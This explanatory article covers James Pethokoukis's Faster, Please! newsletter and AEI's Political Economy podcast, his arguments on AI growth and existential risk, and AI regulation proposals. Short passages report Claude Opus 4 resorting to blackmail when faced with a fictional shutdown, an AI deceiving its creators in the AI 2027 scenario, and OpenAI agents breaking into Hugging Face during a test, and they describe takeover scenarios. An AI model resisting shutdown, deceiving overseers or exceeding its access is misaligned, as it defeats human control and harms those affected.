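# The Faster, Please! newsletter and the Political Economy podcast

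## What are Faster, Please! and Political Economy, and how are they connected?

Faster, Please! is a newsletter about technological progress and economic growth. James Pethokoukis, an economic policy analyst, writes it on Substack. Political Economy is an interview podcast that Pethokoukis hosted for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. Since 2022 he has also run a podcast named after the newsletter, Faster, Please! — The Podcast.

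The Faster, Please! newsletter and the Political Economy podcast have different owners and subjects. AI comes up constantly in the newsletter but was only an occasional topic in the podcast's last two years of episodes. The two are easy to mix up because they have the same host and some of the same guests, and AEI's website lists the newsletter's output among the institute's own work.

### Pethokoukis and the Up Wing

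Pethokoukis came to AEI from journalism. He had been Washington columnist for Reuters Breakingviews, the commentary arm of Thomson Reuters, and business editor at US News & World Report, according to Brookings' *James Pethokoukis* page. By January 2013 he was AEI's "Money & Politics columnist-blogger" and a contributor to the business channel CNBC, according to an archived copy of AEI's *James Pethokoukis* page. On a podcast from the technology policy think tank ITIF (2024), the hosts introduced him as a senior fellow and the DeWitt Wallace Chair at AEI, a CNBC contributor, and the writer and editor of AEIdeas, the institute's blog.

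His book *The Conservative Futurist: How to Create the Sci-Fi World We Were Promised* came out in 2023, according to Foresight Institute's *James Pethokoukis* page. It covers largely the same topics as the newsletter. An interview about the book on CEI's *Free the Economy podcast* covered economic growth, Star Trek, attitudes to risk and government funding for basic research.

The newsletter has its own terms, including Up Wing and Down Wing. Pethokoukis (2022), in *Forget about Left Wing and Right Wing*, argued that the divide between Up Wing and Down Wing is the political divide that matters most in America. Up Wingers believe that tomorrow can be better than today if people choose to make it so. They accept the uncomfortable change that comes with fast growth, and they expect that growth to come from scientific discovery, invention and ambitious new companies. Down Wingers, on his account,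 see stagnation as a permanent part of American life. They think the economy is zero-sum, expect any extra growth to enrich Silicon Valley billionaires and harm the environment, and cannot imagine what jobs will replace the ones that robots take.

The futurist Fereidoun M. Esfandiary coined the term in the 1970s. He was an early figure in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology, and went by FM-2030 because he hoped to live to that year. Pethokoukis traces his own version of the term to Herman Kahn, a Cold War theorist of nuclear war who later turned to forecasting. Kahn's 1976 book *The Next 200 Years* predicted general affluence and, eventually, human mastery of the solar system.

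The Up Wing category does cut across party lines. Pethokoukis's examples in 2022 included the liberal columnist Ezra Klein and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and his list of past Up Wing achievements included large public programmes such as Social Security, the Marshall Plan and the interstate highways. The Down Wing category is weaker because it is an opponent's description, with no named Down Winger to check it against, and it combines beliefs that people often hold separately. Someone can doubt that new jobs will arrive in time for displaced workers and still want a base on the Moon. Combining these beliefs matters for AI because Pethokoukis has since explained opposition to it in similar terms. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all mental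 work) to an aversion to risk and disruption.

### The newsletter since 2021

The newsletter was running by April 2021, but its exact start date is unclear. An early issue, Pethokoukis's *America's possible post-pandemic boom* (2021), is undated, but it discusses President Biden's new infrastructure plan and a Fox News broadcast from "earlier this month", which suggests it was published in April. It also mentions a previous issue, so it was not the first. The oldest dated issue in a list Pethokoukis compiled a year later is from 25 April 2021.

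In that early issue, Pethokoukis also comes close to stating the newsletter's purpose. The economist Mark Zandi had forecast that US productivity growth (growth in output per hour of work) would recover from the rate of just over 1% a year that followed the financial crisis. Pethokoukis welcomed the forecast but pointed out that even this recovery would fall well short of some earlier ones. He was confident that the country could do better, and added, "It's why I write Faster, Please! every week." The newsletter's aim was therefore economic before it had anything to do with AI. On the front page of *Faster, Please!*, Pethokoukis has since widened that aim to a better world through "technological innovation, economic growth, and pro-progress culture."

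Even so, the newsletter covered AI from its first year. The 2022 list includes a September 2021 issue on how to get an AI-powered economy and a March 2022 issue on whether AI was finally ready to speed up US growth. Pethokoukis was already looking to AI as a cure for slow productivity growth before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The newsletter's format has changed several times. The April 2021 issue opened with a quotation, followed by four short pieces of 300 to 400 words and a list of links with comments. A year later, *Progress is hard* (Pethokoukis, 2022) centered on a single essay. The issue also included "5 Quick Questions", a short written interview, in this case with Avi Goldfarb on machine learning as a general-purpose technology (one that, like electricity, has uses across the economy), and ended with a set of brief items called "Micro Reads".

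By 2026 the essays and interviews came out as separate posts during the week, and a digest, the Week in Review, collected them at the weekend. *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis, 2026) lists each item with its publication day and length. That week's items were two essays, of 881 and 1,380 words, and a 34-minute podcast with the technology analyst Azeem Azhar. The digest gives an excerpt from an essay or a favourite exchange from an interview, and is also billed as including the week's Up Wing and Down Wing news.

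Some of this material is free and some is paid, and the format does not fully determine which. The 2022 issue with Goldfarb and Week in Review #43 are both marked "Paid" on Substack. Pethokoukis's October 2026 essay *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’*, which compares AI pessimism with the plot of a science-fiction novel, is not. For an older issue about Senator Josh Hawley and human enhancement, Pethokoukis made the opening free and offered a seven-day trial with access to the full archive. Podcast episodes have generally been free. Their notes describe them as public and mention bonus episodes for subscribers.

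### Political Economy

Political Economy is the older show and belongs to AEI. Apple Podcasts lists *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis* as active from 2012 to 2025, with AEI Podcasts as the creator and AEI as the copyright holder. According to its description there, the show has weekly interviews with economists, business leaders and academics, and listeners can find transcripts and blog posts on AEI's website.

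By 2024, AEI's *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis* no longer came out "each week". Episode 317 was released on 20 August 2024, episode 318 on 19 November, and episode 319 on 28 January 2025. From then to November 2025, the published lists show twelve episodes, a little over one a month.

Most episodes of *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis* had nothing to do with AI. Going by the dates on the hosting service Blubrry, episodes from 2025 covered tariffs, Social Security, housing (twice), retirement saving, military readiness and novels that conservatives might enjoy. Several guests were Pethokoukis's colleagues at AEI, including Derek Scissors, who discussed the trade war with China. Three episodes from 2024 and 2025 relate to AI, each from a different angle.

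The interview most directly about policy is "Regulating AI", a 2024 episode of AEI's *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis* with Bronwyn Howell. According to the episode notes, the policy debate is a guessing game on all sides, new technology comes with no guarantees, and innovation always takes a leap of faith. Pethokoukis asked Howell what recent history can teach regulators who face that uncertainty. The framing leans towards his own view, since it treats some unknown risk as a normal part of progress.

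In August 2024 Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, spent 26 minutes on AEI's *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis* discussing the contest over computer chips. The episode notes list AI alongside smartphones, cars and military systems as things that depend on chips. The third episode, "Allies, Autocrats, and AI", appeared on 11 November 2025. Despite its title, it was mainly about America's place in a changing world order. The guest, foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands, argued that the United States had acted less as an "ordering power" under the Trump administration than it had over the past century.

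The Brands interview is the latest episode of *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis* and was still at the top of a listing from April 2026. The podcast had already gone three months without an episode in 2024, but the current year-long gap makes it more likely that the show has ended. AEI has not confirmed this, and no announcement of a closure, a return or a successor has surfaced.

The sources also disagree on how many episodes there are. AEI's numbering reached 321 in February 2025. Apple showed 200 episodes of AEI's *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis* in June 2024 and only 201 in 2026, although at least 14 new ones had come out in between. The Winamp player showed 218 in December 2024. Most likely, the feed holds about 200 episodes and drops the oldest as new ones arrive, while some apps keep the dropped episodes. Apple's start date of 2012 doesn't quite fit this explanation, since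 the earliest episodes should be gone, unless Apple stores the date separately. If this explanation is right, AEI's numbering is the better guide to how many interviews Pethokoukis recorded, and the nine episodes after February 2025 would bring the total to about 330.

### The newsletter's podcast

The *Faster, Please!* newsletter's podcast has a narrower focus. On Apple Podcasts, Pethokoukis promises conversations "several times a month" about speeding up scientific discovery, technological innovation and economic growth. The feed is in his name and does not list AEI as publisher.

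The guests reflect the subjects Pethokoukis covers. In April 2024 the historian Spencer Weart appeared on *Faster, Please!* to explain the fear of nuclear energy. Between November 2025 and February 2026 Pethokoukis interviewed two people about space, one about nuclear power and one about climate policy. In the same period he interviewed the journalist Dorian Lynskey about stories of the end of the world, including those about AI. Researchers and investors who work on AI are frequent guests.

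It has also become the busier of the two shows. The directory Play Podcasts counted 95 episodes of Pethokoukis's *Faster, Please!* podcast by June 2026, released about every two weeks with a median length of 28 minutes. AEI's site listed episode 105 on 17 September 2026 and episode 113 on 20 November, or eight new episodes in about nine weeks.

It is unclear whether the newsletter's podcast has replaced Political Economy. The interviews are about as long, and the shows have shared at least one guest. James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, discussed infrastructure on Political Economy in January 2025 and on the newsletter's podcast in November 2026. But the two shows ran side by side for three years, and the newsletter's podcast became more frequent only in the summer of 2026, more than six months after the Brands episode. Pethokoukis may simply have focused on the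 newsletter because that was where he had subscribers.

### From recording to transcript

Coleman's second interview shows how an episode moves from one outlet to the next. Pethokoukis (2026) released the conversation in *Build, baby, build* on Friday 20 November as number 113, just after the Senate had passed a bill to speed up infrastructure permits. The page has the recording, a list of topics with starting times (the effect on data centres begins at 27:50) and several edited highlights. In one, Coleman describes what he considers the bill's biggest change. If a court finds fault with the government's environmental review of a project, the agency must improve the review, but the project can go ahead in the meantime.

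Pethokoukis announced that a lightly edited transcript of the full conversation would appear in Saturday's Week in Review, and suggested Substack's automatic transcript as an alternative. Both pieces also appear on AEI's website, in a list of recent work beside Pethokoukis's blog article *AI at the Ground-Level for Business* (2026). Podcast #113 is dated 20 November and filed as multimedia, while Week in Review #57 is dated 21 November and filed as commentary. An AEI post titled "A Positive Take on the Federal Permitting Bill" followed on 23 November and may well have grown out of the interview, since it covers the same subject.

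Until late 2025, Pethokoukis published full transcripts on the podcast's episode pages. *The US economy at midyear*, from the summer of 2025, includes the transcript of episode 79, with the economic analyst Joey Politano, below the recording. The practice changed between two consecutive episodes. On 20 November 2025, Pethokoukis still published the full transcript of a conversation with Tom Davidson, who studies AI and explosive growth at the research group Forethought. On 4 December, for an interview with the space policy analyst Casey Dreier, he told readers to look for the transcript in the Week in Review. He also dropped "(+transcript)" from the episode titles at that point.

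The digest was probably quite new at that point. Number 43 is from 2 August 2026 and number 57 from 21 November. At that pace, or at one a week, number 1 would have come out in September or October 2025, assuming the numbering began with the first digest.

The move made transcripts harder to get for readers who do not pay. In July 2026, Pethokoukis put the transcript at the end of *FP! Week In Review #42*. He did the same in #43, but that issue is marked "Paid" and its free text breaks off well before the end. Substack does offer to unlock that post for free instead of subscribing. Anyone can still listen to the interview, but the transcript, which a policy analyst or journalist would want to quote, is at least sometimes behind a paywall. Political Economy's listing, by contrast, directed listeners to AEI's public website for transcripts.

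### What AEI republishes

Material moves mainly from the newsletter to AEI. The institute lists podcast episodes and Weeks in Review by their Faster, Please! titles, alongside the free two- or three-minute articles Pethokoukis writes for AEIdeas. Examples of material moving the other way are hard to find. No known issue of the newsletter reprints a Political Economy transcript, and that show's notes list AEI and the podcast network Ricochet as places to find it, but not Substack.

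The newsletter's formal status is a little unclear. Its Substack pages carry a copyright notice in Pethokoukis's own name, and he sells the subscriptions there. Yet Hachette Book Group's *James Pethokoukis* page describes the newsletter, alongside the blog, as something he writes at AEI. The simplest reading is that Faster, Please! is a personal publication that AEI also counts as the work of one of its scholars. Political Economy was AEI's own programme, which Pethokoukis hosted.

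## How does the newsletter weigh AI's economic promise against its dangers?

Pethokoukis expects AI to speed up economic growth, and he accepts that it could also cause a catastrophe. He rarely treats this as a trade-off. He thinks growth makes a society rich and capable enough to handle the dangers of new technology. The economics he cites partly supports this view, but only under an assumption about speed that may not hold for AI.

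### The growth case

Pethokoukis set out the growth case in two essays at the start of 2025, both summarised in an unsigned online catalogue of his newsletter issues. In "A (new) American Golden Age", from 20 January, he argued that AI might double or triple the economy's baseline growth rate. He also counted on a nuclear revival, about $1 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure, and America's deep capital markets. He warned that the outcome would depend on policy towards building permits, immigration and trade.

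According to the same summary, an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year would cut projected federal debt in 2054 from 166% of GDP to 124%. Over thirty years, that extra growth would make the economy about 16% larger, which by itself would lower the ratio to roughly 143%, only about half of the projected fall. For the rest, the government would have to collect more tax as incomes rise and use it to borrow less.

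In "The Formula for the Future", from 17 February, Pethokoukis argued that growth needs computing power, abundant energy and entrepreneurial capitalism. He saw them as a cycle in which each strengthens the others, and his example was Stargate, a project to build huge data centres for AI. He thought that slow regulation, and the principle of holding back a new technology until it is known to be safe, could break the cycle. He agreed with Herman Kahn that taking no risk is the greatest risk.

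### Better models and slow firms

By the autumn of 2026, Pethokoukis was asking readers to wait for AI's economic benefits. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Real-World Frictions* (2026), a short AEIdeas article, he wrote that AI might well have a major economic impact beyond the investment boom, but that "patience continues to be required." *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution* (2026) discusses a Federal Reserve paper that found AI had played little or no part in the recent rise in US productivity growth. The finding didn't surprise Pethokoukis, and he still expected the effect to come. Three days later, in *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI* (2026), he attributed the delay to a familiar stage in economic history, when firms have a powerful technology but are still learning to use it profitably. At the end of November, he predicted that many established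 firms would eventually learn to use AI efficiently, while new firms would build themselves around it from the start.

AI models can improve quickly even when uptake is slow. A test of a model measures its performance on a task, but national productivity also depends on how much of the country's work firms give to it. Suppose firms use AI for 5% of all working hours. If a better model raises the time saved in those hours from 20% to 40%, the total saving across the economy rises only from 1% to 2%. Some work also has to be done in steps, and speeding up one step achieves little if the next still takes a week.

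Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time needed to release human-level AI, get it past regulators and train it for particular jobs. It gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. The gap could be short if AI becomes very good at managing its own introduction. Earlier technologies could not do that, so AI may spread faster than the historical pattern Pethokoukis relies on would suggest.

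He applies the same reasoning to jobs. In *What Robot Trucks Tells About the Future of AI and Jobs* (2026), Pethokoukis said that readers should treat forecasts of mass job losses with "extreme skepticism" if they ignore real-world bottlenecks. This is reasonable, but the same bottlenecks would also hold back the growth he hopes for. In *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (2026), he cited a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. About 80% of each group thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like the world of 2026. As Pethokoukis points out, this shows how many people would be surprised by a transformation, but it is weak evidence about whether one is coming.

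### Growth as a source of safety

Pethokoukis made his main argument about the dangers in *AI acceleration*, a free Faster, Please! essay from January 2025. It begins with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had predicted human-level AI by the late 2020s and perhaps superintelligence soon after. As Pethokoukis reads him, Aschenbrenner most feared that superintelligence would give many people cheap access to new weapons of mass destruction. But Aschenbrenner had also written an economics paper with Philip Trammell suggesting that faster technological progress usually makes humanity safer.

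*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a hazard rate, the yearly probability of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Society passes through each level of technology once, so total risk depends on the hazard at each level and the time spent there. Doubling the pace of progress halves the time spent at every level, which lowers total risk. This benefit disappears if advanced technology never becomes safe enough, because a catastrophe is then certain eventually and a temporary speedup cannot prevent it.

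The second channel is wealth, which could eventually lower the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. In a poor society, extra consumption is very valuable, so the planner accepts new risks. As the society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share of output for safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern they call the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution.

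In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the risk to humanity's survival is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so a one-off risk of 1.1% from making the leap would cancel the gain.

### The assumption about speed

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows when the argument holds. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage with a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. Its chance of surviving is 90.5% if the stage lasts 100 years and 95.1% if it lasts 50. If the transition itself carries a further 5% risk at either speed, for example from switching on a new kind of AI, the chance of surviving both is 86.0% at the slow pace and 90.4% at the fast one. But if haste raises the transition risk above about 9.6%, while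 the slow route's stays at 5%, the slow route is safer. The table shows how this limit changes with the yearly risk.

| Yearly risk during the stage | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 50 years | Transition risk above which halving the stage stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 95.1% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 36.6% | 60.5% | 42.5% |

Speed helps a lot when waiting is very dangerous, but when waiting is fairly safe, even a slightly more careless transition cancels the benefit. The argument therefore depends on how much danger comes from living with today's technology and how much from introducing the next one.

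Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the overall effect of faster technological development on risk ambiguous. If each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, going faster doesn't change the total risk. If several risky developments are more dangerous at once than in sequence, going faster can increase it. A good policy response widens the range of cases in which speed helps. The abstract of the 2025 revision, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), is more confident, stating that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high." But a passage from the revision, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that the safest speed has an upper limit if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

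In his Faster, Please! essay, Pethokoukis gave the example that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to risk. That is true if the danger builds up with each year society spends at each step. He left out the case where the danger comes from taking the step itself. There are then ten steps at either pace, and the five-year pace leaves less time to check each one.

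The model also fits AI policy imperfectly. The first channel concerns technology as a whole speeding up, including defences such as vaccines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the result does not cover speeding up only some technologies, which an AI boom may do. The second channel assumes that society can spend the gains from new technology immediately and that governments respond well. Pethokoukis's 2026 articles weaken the assumption about immediate spending. If firms need years to turn better AI into higher output, the new risks may arrive well before the money to deal with them.

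The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model on different grounds. According to a forum summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he argued that Aschenbrenner had tied existential risk to consumption, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the new version withstands his criticism, and it does make the hazard depend directly on technology.

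Pethokoukis concluded the Faster, Please! essay by writing that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more careful about policy in their paper. They write that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since part of the benefit of growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner. They also distinguish their view from that of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto might be read as opposing strict limits altogether. Pethokoukis allows for targeted regulation in the essay, so his position is closer to the paper's than his last line suggests.

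### How much risk is growth worth?

Pethokoukis's Faster, Please! essay also includes a dissent from the Stanford economist Chad Jones. Jones found that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic gain, and that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction.

This conclusion follows from a common assumption in economics that extra consumption is worth less and less, so people should accept less risk as they get richer. In one standard formula, the value of a year of life is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is barely worth living. Someone at ten times that level has 90% of the highest possible value. Infinite wealth would add only the last 10%, so that person should refuse it if it came with more than a 10% chance of death. For someone at a thousand times that level, the limit is 0.1%. Jones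 made an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because extra years add value even when extra consumption adds little.

Jones mostly answers a different question from Trammell and Aschenbrenner. They describe Jones's model as one in which the pace of development does not change total risk and only stopping development does.

In March 2025 two other economists, Growiec and Prettner, quantified the choice in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and split p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, into four probabilities: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and, if they do not, that it later goes wrong and cannot correct its goals (p₄). The total is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If each of the four were 50%, p(doom)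 would be about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner then compare two futures. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. With a takeover, it grows by 5% to 40% a year if the AI is well aligned, but there is a chance that the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once. They ask how large that chance could be before a planner acting for humanity would reject the AI.

The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1, the value of wealth has no ceiling, and the planner accepts a risk of between 5.5% and 91%, depending on growth and on how much the future counts. With a risk aversion of 2, the formula above applies, and the planner accepts a risk of at most about 1 in 75,000. If AI brought 30% growth but certain extinction later, a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year would accept this if extinction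 were at least 42 years away at a risk aversion of 1, or at least 379 years away at a risk aversion of 2.

### Pethokoukis's replies

Pethokoukis (2025) responded to Growiec and Prettner's paper in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, published a day after the date on the paper. He called the paper interesting and conceptually elegant, but took it as a reminder that some people who talk about AI safety really want to shut development down. He also highlighted the finding that even a much less risk-averse society would give up over 90% of its consumption to prevent extinction by AI. His reading goes further than the paper. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would often prefer not to build such AI, but they call for stronger safeguards and much more spending on safety research.

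His first objection was that the conclusions depend on unprovable assumptions, and that small changes to them lead to different recommendations. He was right, and the sensitivity may be greater than he realized. The published results can be reproduced only if people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which looks like yearly consumption in dollars with subsistence set at one dollar. With risk aversion of 2, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, changing that figure to 50 times the subsistence level raises the acceptable risk nearly a thousandfold, from about 0.001% to about 1%.

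Even so, 1% is far below the 10–25% that Growiec and Prettner report as the p(doom) of several AI company leaders. Lower risk aversion would remove the conflict, but Pethokoukis cannot easily assume it while relying on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's acceleration paper. In that paper's main model, long-term survival is possible only if risk aversion is above 1. Growth leads to safety in the model because of this assumption, which also makes gambling for more growth look foolish.

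Pethokoukis's best point was his second objection, that the paper leaves out risks that exist without AI, such as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, which AI might help reduce. Growiec and Prettner note that a constant background risk would not change their results qualitatively, but Pethokoukis meant a risk that AI would reduce. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and well-aligned AI would eliminate it. With risk aversion of 2 and a 3% discount rate, the planner would then accept about a 3% chance of immediate extinction to get that AI. These assumptions favor his argument, since AI may also make war and pandemics more likely, yet 3% is still well below 10%.

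The objection that Pethokoukis called deeper is weaker. He quoted Andreessen's claim that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals and does not want to kill anyone because it is not alive. But Growiec and Prettner say plainly that their scenarios need neither consciousness nor hostility. People might hand over decisions because companies that keep humans in charge lose to those that do not. An AI might also follow a badly specified objective and take energy or materials that people need. In one scenario, the AI stops working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it. Pethokoukis would have done better to challenge their assumption that a takeover is irreversible and leaves a single AI in control.

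Pethokoukis still supported some extra spending on AI safety. By his account, Jones's calculations suggest that governments should spend at least 1% of economic output on it, with an average of 8% across many scenarios and an ideal that might be around 16%. Pethokoukis did not adopt any of these figures, but he suggested that a federally funded "moonshot" on AI safety might be justified. Otherwise, he wanted to proceed carefully and adjust along the way.

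### Do warnings backfire?

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people do so little about extinction risks because the risk itself makes them impatient. If people discount the future by 2% a year, a benefit fifty years away counts for about 37% of its full value. If there is also a 1% yearly chance of extinction, it counts for about 22%. This makes long-term investments, including prevention, less attractive. An individual's own death matters less in their framework, because people can partly or fully make up for it by having children who will enjoy the benefit.

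On 8 September 2025, Pethokoukis published "The paradox of p(doom): Why doomer talk makes policy action less likely". The body of the issue is behind a paywall, but according to the unsigned catalogue, he argued that loud warnings of extinction encourage fatalism and short-term thinking, and that people should pair such warnings with constructive policies that favour progress.

The title goes further than the theory. Extinction risk could make people impatient without warnings about it making them less likely to act. Someone who thinks the risk is zero has no reason to spend anything on prevention, so warnings must help at first, and might backfire only once people see catastrophe as likely or unavoidable. Finding that point would take surveys or experiments. Growiec and Prettner themselves present this impatience as a reason humanity spends too little on prevention.

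### RAND's extinction scenarios

In July 2025, Pethokoukis's issue "3 ways that AI could kill us all" discussed *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND. The three ways were all-out nuclear war, engineered pandemics and out-of-control climate engineering. According to the catalogue's summary, Pethokoukis considered them implausible but not impossible. He wanted governments to take them seriously without giving up light regulation. He also stressed RAND's point that true extinction would require both a capable AI and a human or machine determined to cause it.

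That condition makes extinction less likely than a disaster that leaves survivors, but it doesn't cover Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, in which people die as a side effect. It also fits badly with Pethokoukis's reply in March, when he cited Andreessen to dismiss the idea that a machine could have motives. If Andreessen is right, the remaining danger in RAND's scenarios is a person who uses AI to try to kill everyone. This is close to the threat that worried Aschenbrenner most, and faster progress in AI would give such a person better tools sooner.

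## What does the newsletter want governments to do about AI?

Pethokoukis wants the US government to help AI companies build quickly and to make the leading ones open their safety practices to outside checks. He opposes both pausing development and requiring companies to get official approval before they release a model. He also wants the United States to talk to China about superintelligence while the two countries compete to build it.

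### A report card instead of a permit

Official approval of AI models became actively debated after April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that raised fears of AI-driven cyberattacks. On 8 May, Pethokoukis (2026) described in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* how Vice President JD Vance had summoned the heads of AI companies over the risk to small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities. The White House was considering formal oversight, perhaps modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. Pethokoukis responded, "Yikes." He thought it no longer mattered for policy whether Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do, because the model had already changed the debate.

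According to the unsigned catalogue of his newsletter, Pethokoukis argued that AI is mostly a general-purpose technology that existing law covers, and that a heavy approval process would entrench large firms. He proposed that the government instead require AI developers to publish their safety practices and have them independently verified.

The point about existing law works well for everyday uses of AI, since fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot. It works less well for Mythos, the case that started the argument, because laws against hacking are little help to a water utility under attack from abroad.

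Requiring approval before release also leaves a gap, because a model can do harm while it is still being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The analyst Ryan Fedasiuk pointed out on the Faster, Please! podcast that the model involved was unreleased. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late, so both sides of the May argument were partly wrong to focus on release.

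Pethokoukis's worry about large firms rests on fixed costs. If approval cost $20 million per model (an invented figure), that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion and 20% for one with $100 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, but they cannot easily remove the advantage an established firm gets from selling its approved models while a challenger waits for approval. Independent verification also has fixed costs, so a report card would favour large firms too, though probably by less.

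On the same day, his AEI colleague Daniel Lyons argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) that mandatory vetting would do little for security while harming innovation and competition. Two weeks later, the Democratic congressman Liccardo wrote in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* (Liccardo, 2026) that the administration had retreated from the vetting scheme and delayed its executive order.

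### State laws and Amodei's proposals

California had already enacted the disclosure half of the report card. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report critical incidents. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

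Both laws rely on companies to report on themselves, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) pointed out when Illinois legislators passed SB 315. The Illinois law adds the other half of the report card, an independent audit. The governor signed it in July, and the audits will be annual from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Illinois had therefore enacted most of what Pethokoukis wanted within three months of his essay.

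In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much more. The next day Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, quoted and answered his proposals in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland supported most of them but thought them too weak. The table compares Amodei's proposals with the report card and the state laws.

| Law or proposal | What developers must disclose or assess | Who checks | Power to stop a model |
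|---|---|---|---|
| Pethokoukis's report card | Safety practices | Independent verifiers | No approval before release |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; incidents within 15 days | No required outside audit | No approval before release |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework; critical incidents within 72 hours | No required outside audit | No approval before release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety commitments | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 | No approval before release |
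| Amodei's proposals | Risk assessments for each new frontier model; serious incidents | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | Government could block training, internal use or release |

Pethokoukis would still object to the state laws because they come from states. In 2025 he called for federal rules to override the "patchworks" of state laws. The laws do set different deadlines, and only Illinois requires audits. But the leading companies sell the same models across the country, so people in every other state would learn much the same from an audit done for Illinois. Congress may not need to act for a report card to exist.

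Deciding what the auditor checks is a harder problem. In Illinois, the audit tests whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, so a company can pass by promising little. A federal bill, Obernolte-Trahan, would have independent verifiers test the products themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares this to a crash test. A federal body, CAISI, would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the verifiers would report to it at least twice a year. Companies would not need a permit, but if the verifiers found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court. Without a consequence like this, a report card helps only if customers, investors or insurers act on it.

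Amodei's evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee, so they could see things that a company leaves out of its published framework. The blocking power he proposes also differs from the drug-approval model. A drug stays off the market until regulators approve it, whereas Amodei would let a model go ahead unless the government blocked it. Pethokoukis's point about the advantage of firms with approved models is a weaker objection to this veto, though a company that fears a veto may still wait for reassurance.

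Lifland supports the veto but concedes that officials would have to make contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He still trusts officials more than companies to weigh the public's interest against the companies' own. The same weakness limits the report card, because a verifier can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised but may not be able to tell whether those tests would have caught the danger.

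### Racing and talking

Pethokoukis's reasons for rejecting a pause go back to May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In testing, the model had resorted to blackmail when faced with a fictional shutdown. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, compared the episode with "AI 2027", a scenario by Lifland and four others. In that story, the most advanced American AI is caught deceiving its creators in October 2027, and an oversight committee must decide whether to slow development. People lose control to the machines unless the committee chooses to slow down.

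He wrote that this choice might come in two years, in ten, or in the next century, and he opposed an open-ended pause before then. He wanted American companies to keep developing AI, with faster permits for data centres and nuclear reactors. He thought regulation should address particular applications and harms, such as fraud and discrimination, and leave the training of models alone. But he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a proven method for aligning an agent smarter than people, and he supported public funding for research on the problem.

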